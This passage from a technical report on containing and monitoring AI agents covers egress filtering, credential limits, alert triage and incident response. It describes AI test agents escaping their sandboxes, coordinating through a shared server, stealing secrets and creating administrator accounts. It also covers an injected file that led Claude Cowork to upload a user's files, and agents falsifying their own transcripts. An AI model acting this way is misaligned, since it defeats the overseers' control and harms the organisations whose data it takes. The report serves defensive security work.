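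A proxy that decrypts traffic can check much more. The proxy described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on model training, checks each request against an ordered list of rules on the site, the path (which identifies the item requested) and the type of request. For machine-learning tasks, it lets agents download models from Hugging Face but not datasets. For some programming tasks, it allows access to a public package registry but blocks the project the agent is working on and any copies of it, presumably so the agent cannot download the answer.

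| Filter | What it can check | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Address and port | Anything at a permitted address |
| Name-based filter | The name of the site | Any action on a permitted site, including uploads |
| Inspecting proxy | The item requested, the type of request and any credential in it | Misuse that looks like a permitted request |

### Data theft through an approved domain

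Anthropic's Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so the API's domain was on the product's allowlist. Outsiders reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this connection to steal files. In the reported attack, a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

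Anthropic concluded that each entry on an allowlist is a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that domain. If Dana's firm approves a code-hosting site so that her agent can download libraries, it may also give the agent a place to publish the firm's drawings. Similarly, inside a network, a rule that lets an agent contact a build server may also let it run code there, which would be lateral movement and not only data theft.

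To fix the problem, Anthropic added a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to its own virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's, but an intruder with full rights inside the machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only Anthropic's API, so any other approved service that accepts uploads would need a similar check.

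### Internal destinations

Egress rules often focus on internet traffic, but an intruder moving laterally mostly needs internal connections. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a traditional network in which all the servers in a data centre share one segment, so any compromised device in the organisation may be able to contact all of them. Microsegmentation divides the network into smaller segments so that each server can communicate only with the servers its work requires.

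An open segment of 100 servers allows 9,900 one-way connections (100 × 99). If each server needs to contact only three others, segmentation can reduce these to 300.

An organisation can enforce segmentation on network devices, on each host, or in the systems that run its containers, virtual machines and cloud services. According to CISA, network devices can protect old equipment that has no segmentation of its own, but may have limited information about which user or program is connecting. Software on each host can use more information, but someone has to install and maintain it on every host. It is also a weaker choice for the machine an agent runs on, because an agent that gains administrator rights may be able to turn it off.

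Some of the most sensitive internal destinations are easy to miss. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that every virtual machine on Amazon's main cloud service has a local address that supplies temporary credentials to software on that machine. Outsiders cannot contact this address directly, but an agent on the machine normally can. Blocking internet access does not stop the agent's requests to this address, because they never go over the internet.

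The Amazon sandboxes and the test environment of Davidovich and colleagues both block this kind of address. The test environment also blocks private network addresses and checks which address each approved name resolves to, in case the name points back inside the network. If an agent does not need the machine's cloud identity, a network rule that blocks the address also takes away a credential.

A cluster's control plane needs similar protection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which agents have no route to the control plane. They send requests through a gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials and carry out the actions.

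Inbound connections need limits too. Some of Amazon's earlier sandboxes had working outbound blocks but accepted commands without checking who sent them. In a live test, Yan and colleagues ran commands in these sandboxes from an unrelated container in the same cluster. A hijacked agent in that container could have done the same. Each sandbox now has its own access token, and its network rules limit which machines can send it commands.

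### Direct and transitive access

A machine has direct access to a destination if it can connect there on its own, and transitive access if it can get there through another machine or service. In July 2026, OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct access to the internet but had transitive access through the package server.

A list of permitted connections shows only direct access. Suppose Dana's agent can contact only an internal package mirror, build server and file server. The package mirror can contact four outside sites, the build server can contact 20 others, and the file server can contact none. The agent's allowlist contains no outside sites, but the agent may be able to reach as many as 24 through these services.

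The true number is probably lower, because a service provides a way out only if it relays requests or the intruder takes it over. A defender should still count services that are set up not to relay requests, since OpenAI's package server was not supposed to give agents general internet access either. For each service an agent can contact, the defender should check what an intruder could reach from there.

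### OpenAI's network changes

After discovering its agents' role in the attack, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. Its longer-term plan has four main parts:

- **Fewer destinations.** Research clusters can connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, with limits on indirect paths through shared services and private network links.
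- **No internet access for high-risk work.** Technical controls block both direct and transitive access. These jobs can use only a service that supplies cached web content, and only when a specific workflow needs it.
- **Two network layers.** The separate sandbox and cluster controls described earlier limit which internal destinations high-risk jobs can contact, as well as external ones.
- **Fixed boundaries.** Neither a job nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits or create a new way out.

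The ban on changing boundaries addresses the failure of 19 July, when agents created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account. Network rules do little to stop an intruder who can gain permission to change them.

The cache is probably the part of the plan that most needs testing. Other research jobs may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves them individually, so the service has to keep those jobs apart from the high-risk ones. In May, agents in an unrelated job were able to publish content through OpenAI's web cache, a service for retrieving it. They used the cache with leaked user tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and put a relay application online there.

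OpenAI plans to have its own models attack the new environment regularly. These tests should provide better evidence than the design alone, particularly if they include the services agents are allowed to use.

### Limits on credentials

An agent that holds a key can both use it and reveal it. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose giving the key instead to a broker, a trusted program that performs a narrow set of actions for the agent. Dana's agent might ask the broker to retrieve one drawing from the file server, and the broker would log in without showing the agent the key. The researchers built a prototype and described a plan to test it against prompt injection and misuse.

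*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in healthcare. An audit had found 12 keys in a configuration file. The new design puts credentials in a separate container, so the agent's container never holds them. This stops a hijacked agent from copying the keys, but the agent can still use them through the other container. An intruder therefore has whatever access that container offers for as long as they control the agent.

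Different credential limits interrupt an attack at different points:

| Limit | What an intruder loses | What an intruder may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Key kept outside the sandbox | The chance to copy the key and use it from another machine | Anything the broker will do for the agent |
| Token scoped to one task | Access to other services and actions | Misuse the access that the task needs |
| Short lifetime | Use of the token after it expires | Act before then, or obtain a new one |
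| Separate identity for each agent | Access that other agents need | Use the hijacked agent's own access |
| Fast revocation | Use of the credential once defenders respond | Use other credentials already stolen |

Claude Cowork combines several of these limits. It keeps the user's credentials out of the virtual machine and gives the machine a per-session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own access.

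Short credential lifetimes protect best against an intruder who collects credentials and returns later. In the Marimo intrusion, a 15-minute token stolen at the start would have expired long before the intruder tried it on the cloud account. But a token issued just before that step would have lasted through the rest of the attack, which took less than six minutes. An agent that issues one command every 1.4 seconds can issue about 640 commands before a 15-minute token expires.

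The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving AI agents credentials that expire when the job is complete, which is better than expiry after a fixed period if the job is short. They also advise organisations to revoke elevated rights immediately after use and to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

Separate identities make it practical to revoke one agent's access. OpenAI's package-server credential was shared, so its use could not be traced to a particular agent, and cancelling it would have affected every job that relied on it. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and having services refuse any agent or key not listed.

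A revoked credential also has to stop working everywhere it is used. The agencies warn that systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup may continue to apply a permission after an administrator has withdrawn it. Checking every request avoids this but makes each request depend on the checking service. An administrator also has to revoke the right credential, which Cline failed to do, and remove anything the intruder created with it. In its response on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

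### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company has two controls, and each fails to stop 1% of attacks. The chance that both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails in the same attack:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Controls A and B each fail in 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of attacks, or one in 10,000. If both controls trust the same service and all their failures come from attacks through it, B fails whenever A does. Both then fail in 1% of attacks, and the second control adds no protection.

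Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a weakness in a shared service defeats both controls in 0.1% of attacks, and their other failures are independent. Each control still fails in 1% of attacks, but both fail in about 0.108%. The shared weakness accounts for a tenth of each control's failures, yet it makes a joint failure nearly 11 times as likely as it would be if the controls were independent.

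In OpenAI's July escape, the sandbox and the outbound block shared a weakness, because both let the agent contact the package server. Another filter with the same exception would not have closed that route. OpenAI now says each security objective needs several independent controls. Its two new network layers will meet this standard only if they don't both rely on the same exposed service or administrator account.

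Independence between controls matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting past two controls that fail together 0.01% of the time, and a 63% chance if they fail together 1% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker who finds a hole can use it again. If agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, only one of them has to find the hole.

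### What the limits cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how security restrictions affected 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Their strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, reduced success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%.

These figures overstate how much egress control limits agents, because the policy also restricted file changes and administrator rights. Network limits alone ruled out only one of the seven impossible tasks. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and then to 65.1% under the full policy, so most of the drop came before any network limits applied.

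The network rules were fairly permissive, however. The allowlist contained 205 domains, based on the default list for the web version of Claude Code, and when a download was blocked, agents could often find a substitute on a permitted site. A much shorter list would probably have caused more failures. A longer list is easier to work with but, by Anthropic's reasoning, also gives an attacker more capabilities. The experiment measured the performance lost but not the security gained, so it cannot show the best balance between the two.

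Even when agents succeed, they may take longer. Nearly a quarter of the runs under the strictest policy hit a network block, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals. In a closer study of two tasks, almost all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds. Clear refusals can reduce this waste. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with the reason, so tools do not wait for a reply that will never come.

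Blocking outbound traffic can also make correct code fail its tests. Yan and colleagues tested 500 reference fixes for programming problems and found that 11 (2.2%) received a different verdict when they denied outbound traffic. A company that blocks the network on its build server may therefore need to repair some of its tests first. Amazon's inbound and outbound guards increased the time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, which matters little for a task that lasts several minutes.

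Inspecting encrypted traffic adds work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing certificates in the sandbox and configuring common package managers to trust the proxy. The proxy can read any passwords or tokens in the traffic it decrypts, which makes it an attractive target. A company might reasonably inspect only traffic to sites that accept uploads and use simpler rules based on site names elsewhere.

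Maintaining exceptions is probably the greatest long-term burden. Programmers need access to new sites for new projects, and nobody has much reason to remove access to the old ones. Segmentation also takes upkeep, because administrators have to find out which systems depend on each other before changing the rules and then keep the rules up to date. CISA recommends introducing segmentation in phases, perhaps one application at a time.

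The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial that makes exceptions easier to control. Each sandbox starts with access to common development services, and programmers list any additional domains in a file stored with the project's code. A colleague can then review each addition, which might otherwise sit unseen on one person's laptop. The university calls the approach provisional and warns that an agent can still misuse an allowed service.

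Companies can also limit exceptions by time. The training environments in *Avalon-M1* can have broad network access during setup and switch to a stricter policy before the agent runs its first command. On an existing network, administrators can run the same proxy in audit mode, which records what a new policy would refuse without blocking anything. This lets them find legitimate connections before enforcing the policy, although a list based only on past traffic could also allow connections that an intruder is already using.

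## Monitoring, detection and response

Even with limits on traffic and credentials, a hijacked agent can still misuse the connections and keys it legitimately has. Monitoring is the main way to detect this misuse, but it helps only if someone understands the alert and stops the agent in time. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Hugging Face had warnings that they did not act on quickly enough.

### What each record shows

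Suppose hostile text hijacks Dana's coding agent. The agent finds one of Omar's old keys on her laptop and uses it to log in to the file server. There it finds a cloud credential and uses it to create an administrator account in the firm's cloud service. Each of the firm's records would capture part of the attack.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Host activity | A program that the agent started opened an old key file | Whether Dana wanted this |
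| Network flows | The laptop connected to the file server, with the time and amount of data | Which account logged in, and what it did |
| Logins and token use | Omar's key logged in from Dana's laptop for the first time | Whether Omar was using it |
| Cloud control actions | The file server's credential created an administrator account | How someone obtained the credential |
| The agent's tool calls and reasoning | The agent's commands, and often its reasons for them | What the programs it started did afterwards |

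Together, and within a few minutes of each other, these entries are hard to explain except as an intrusion. Any one of them alone could have an innocent explanation. For example, Omar might have borrowed Dana's laptop.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends pairing host records with audit records from clusters and cloud services. Both are needed because host records can show someone collecting a credential, while cloud records can show someone using it later from an unfamiliar address.

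An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and defenders have no equivalent when the intruder is human. But agents can falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a company also needs other records.

### The base-rate problem

Attacks are so rare among ordinary events that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The Los Alamos dataset contains about 1.65 billion events over 58 days. A detector that flagged one harmless event in a million would raise about 1,650 false alarms, or 28 a day. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, an analyst would spend about seven hours a day on them.

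Suppose an attack during those 58 days consisted of 100 events and the detector caught 90 of them. The analyst would have 1,740 alerts, of which about 5% were real:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,650) ≈ 0.05

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report that a security operations centre normally receives between 10,000 and 100,000 alerts a day, the vast majority of them false. They also report that published detectors often have false-positive rates under 5% on the Los Alamos data. A 5% rate applied to every event in that data would mean 1.4 million false alarms a day. But a detector might instead classify whole login sessions or a day of one machine's activity, so its false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows which unit it applies to.

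Correlating alarms from different detectors can reduce false alarms much further than tuning a single detector. Suppose one detector flags unusual reading of key files, another flags first-time logins, and each falsely flags one machine in a thousand per day. Across the dataset's 17,684 machines, each would produce about 18 false alarms a day. If their false alarms were independent, both would flag the same machine on the same day only about once in the dataset's 58 days.

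However, a team that waits for both alarms will miss attacks that trigger only one. If each alarm independently detects 90% of attacks, both will go off in only 81%. The alarms are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a programmer setting up a new laptop might well read old keys and log in to unfamiliar servers on the same morning. A reasonable compromise is to record single alarms and page someone only when several coincide. The system that Vallabhaneni and colleagues built similarly requires evidence from at least two sources before it returns a verdict.

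Decoy credentials avoid much of the base-rate problem. A decoy is a fake key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any attempt to use it deserves attention. Anthropic's marker string in Slack applied the same idea to text, and OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems.

Decoys may work particularly well against agents, which lose little by trying every key they find. If an intruder finds ten keys, one of them a decoy, they have a 30% chance of using the decoy if they try three at random, and are certain to use it if they try all ten. The agents in the July attack repeatedly tested the credentials they collected, which a decoy would detect. A decoy would also catch an agent that nobody had hijacked but was trying keys it had no permission to use. It would not detect an intruder who tries only the right key.

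### Detection in the July 2026 attack

Hugging Face recognised the July attack but did not wake anyone promptly, while OpenAI had several early warnings but did not understand how serious they were.

| Date | What people or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not realise the board existed |
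| 27 June | OpenAI received an alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections on particular ports | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI received an alert after its package server failed | Responders found an administrator-level compromise and took the server offline; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
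| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's systems connected several weak signals | Staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about unusual requests involving the package server's identities | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |

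Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and correlating those alerts revealed the compromise. Many of the individual signals were weak. The company's later account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes a successful path hidden among thousands of failed attempts. About 4,900 of the 17,600 recovered actions took place before the agents reached Hugging Face, so its own systems could have detected at most the remaining 12,700.

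Secondary accounts differ on what went wrong next. Anzenna, a security company, reports that the system correlated the signals correctly but did not raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call received a page. noze reports that correlation was missing. Anzenna's version fits better with Hugging Face's first disclosure, which credits correlation with exposing the attack. Anzenna also points out that Hugging Face has not said when the alert appeared, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time the company lost. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

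By OpenAI's account, its responders worked out on 27 June that agents in a hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They had most of the important facts two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI failed to act on them and the test continued.

The response on 5 July was better, since staff closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. But they treated the incident mainly as a break-in at one server. If the leaders had understood that the agents were cooperating through that server, they might not have restarted the tests two days later.

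OpenAI mostly failed to notice the attack between 8 and 18 July. Its report describes no alert from that period, although on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked a connection from an agent that had just taken over its virtual machine. An attempted connection from a supposedly isolated test is a useful signal even when it is blocked. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

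The most damaging delay inside OpenAI's network was on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff only began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took over the package server's host and created an administrator account. The theft of the secrets came first, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response within an hour could have prevented all three.

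By comparing their findings, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they had been investigating different parts of the same attack. When OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

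### OpenAI's new monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mostly on its staff's coding agents and many of its training runs. OpenAI says the monitors did not run on the tests involved in the attack. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and whenever a model in its newer Astra class uses tools for any purpose.

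OpenAI is also setting a common standard for monitoring identities, networks and cloud control actions across its research systems, and adding host sensors to detect privilege escalation. Automated probes will regularly check that the controls work. Staff will get a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. Once a severe alert has paged someone, responders have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the agent could run for an hour after the monitor first flagged it. One agent that Unit 42 tracked ran a command every 1.4 seconds, which would be about 2,600 commands in that hour. OpenAI is working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants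 automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test was retrospective, and OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident, while reviewing old runs, to make the monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. The result might not hold for a new attack that looks different. OpenAI also doesn't publish the monitors' false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flags everything would pass the same test.

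Even if the claim is right, a page only gives people a chance to act. The port-sweep alert arrived about two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the new monitors would have needed to alert anyone, and OpenAI let the test continue. The rule that responders must pause a run they cannot clear may therefore matter more than the monitors, because it makes pausing the default when responders are uncertain.

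### Blind spots and unusual but harmless work

Isolating an agent can hide it from security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to look for suspicious programs. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software could not monitor the agent's activity. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine containing the agent also keeps the endpoint software out, so the virtual machine appears from the host as a single opaque process.

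Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs from the virtual machine afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company could put a sensor inside the virtual machine, but an intruder with full rights there might turn it off. Monitoring the boundary is safer because the agent's network connections and credential requests have to pass through components there that the agent doesn't control.

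Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that if hostile text causes an agent to send files through an approved service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore inspects tool outputs before the model reads them, although this slows the agent and does not catch everything.

Coding agents also cause false alarms, because their normal work looks like an intrusion. They start shells, search hundreds of files, download software and write programs that run immediately. An endpoint rule designed for an accountant's laptop would go off constantly on Dana's. The simplest fix, trusting everything the agent does, would also hide a hijacking.

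Elastic recommends judging outcomes instead of trusting or distrusting a whole tool. It would reduce alerts about routine activity, such as repeated software installations on a build machine, but keep alerts for reading cloud credentials, using them in new ways, or connecting to an unusual destination, even when an approved agent is responsible. This is sensible, but Elastic's demonstration that its products could follow the Hugging Face attack used mock data based on public reports, so it cannot show how many other alerts analysts would have had to review at the same time.

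Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an agent rather than a person. Agents may repeat an action that has already worked, or follow a technically difficult step with a malformed command. These signs would help investigators attribute an attack, but they are less useful to a company that runs its own agents, because a well-behaved agent makes the same mistakes as a hijacked one.

The security company Sophos thinks it matters little whether an intruder is a human or an AI, because the same signals catch both. It sees speed as the difference. It calls the July attack loud and says that existing detections caught it. Sophos has also found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways around endpoint software, with nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Future attacks may be quieter than the July attack, in which the agents apparently made little effort to hide from Hugging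 Face.

### Language models as investigators

Language models might be able to read thousands of alerts at machine speed, which people cannot do. Hugging Face says models helped it analyse the attackers' log in hours rather than the usual days. The evidence from controlled studies is more mixed, although it comes from models released in 2025.

Lateral movement was the hardest of the four tasks on which Anand and colleagues tested five models. On logs from a public dataset of simulated attacks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 lateral movements and raised 30 false alarms, so about one in five of its reports was correct. Its false-positive rate was only 0.05% because the logs contained 61,121 lines, but those lines covered 500 seconds of activity, so it raised a false alarm about every 17 seconds. The researchers had chosen some of the harmless logs because another detector had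 wrongly flagged them, so ordinary logs would probably produce fewer false alarms.

The models did better when they had to decide whether an existing alert was real. On the same dataset, all five models recognised all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the harmless log sections and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate. These results suggest using a model to sort and explain alerts from other systems, not to search raw logs unaided. Newer models may do much better at both tasks, but a company should measure this on its own logs, including how often the model flags harmless activity.

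Hugging Face first gave its logs to leading commercial models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to Anzenna, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face says the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. SANS expects security chiefs to recognise this obstacle before any other part of the incident.

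Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. This also meant that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. The company recommends that other defenders choose and vet such a model before they need it, and stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A model developer could also give verified responders wider access, but a company under attack has little time to apply for it.

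An open-weight model may be an adequate substitute. In tests by Anand and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick was the only model to sort one set of alerts without a mistake when the logs were in the researchers' preferred format. But on the public dataset, it found only 1 of the 19 lateral movements. These uneven results are a good reason to test a backup model on realistic logs before it is needed.

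### The order of a response

When a company suspects that someone has hijacked an agent, or that the agent has overstepped its task, it should usually respond in this order:

1. Stop the agent and everything it has started, including any programs and tunnels still running. A working agent can steal or create new credentials while staff are revoking the old ones.
2. Revoke its credentials. This comes before isolating machines because a copied key works from elsewhere. Staff should revoke everything the agent could have read, and not just the keys that appear in the logs.
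3. Isolate the machines and accounts it reached. The graph of machines and credentials can help staff decide where to cut, and they should include services that could relay the agent's traffic.
4. Preserve evidence. Staff should copy disks, logs and the agent's transcript before anyone cleans up, and store the copies where the agent's credentials do not work.
5. Rebuild from a trusted copy, with the original flaw fixed. Removing only the files and accounts that investigators have found could leave others behind.

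Hugging Face's experience shows why the second step should be so broad. According to noze, the company's first automated scan found only about a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded the data. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Replacing only the secrets found in the first scan would have left most of the stolen ones working.

Preserving evidence also allowed OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack, because it found the Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the agents' outside account. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs it recovered from the hijacked machine that the agents used as their base. Neither company owned that machine, and the logs might have disappeared if someone had deleted the machine.

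The order can change. Stopping a program destroys whatever it holds only in memory. If an agent runs in a virtual machine, it may be better to freeze the machine, which stops the agent and preserves the evidence. If an agent controls a system people depend on, such as hospital appointments, staff may have to cut its access to other systems first and arrange a replacement before turning it off.

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the affected cluster. Three days later it reported that it had shut down every job using the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more. A company that doesn't know where all its agents are running will struggle to shut them down.

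How much of this to automate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Cutting off the payroll server because of a false alarm could leave people unpaid, but pausing Dana's agent for 15 minutes would barely inconvenience her. Even with the 28 false alarms a day in the earlier example, a large organisation would lose only seven hours of agent time a day to automatic pauses. It therefore makes sense to pause agents automatically but ask a person before isolating important servers.

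A person who is asked to approve a response to an alert needs time to consider the request. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require human approval for every change their system makes to the network, and report a median of 6.3 seconds for the whole cycle from detection to approval. That is fast for the software, but an analyst who approves a shutdown about six seconds after the first alert can hardly have read the evidence for it.
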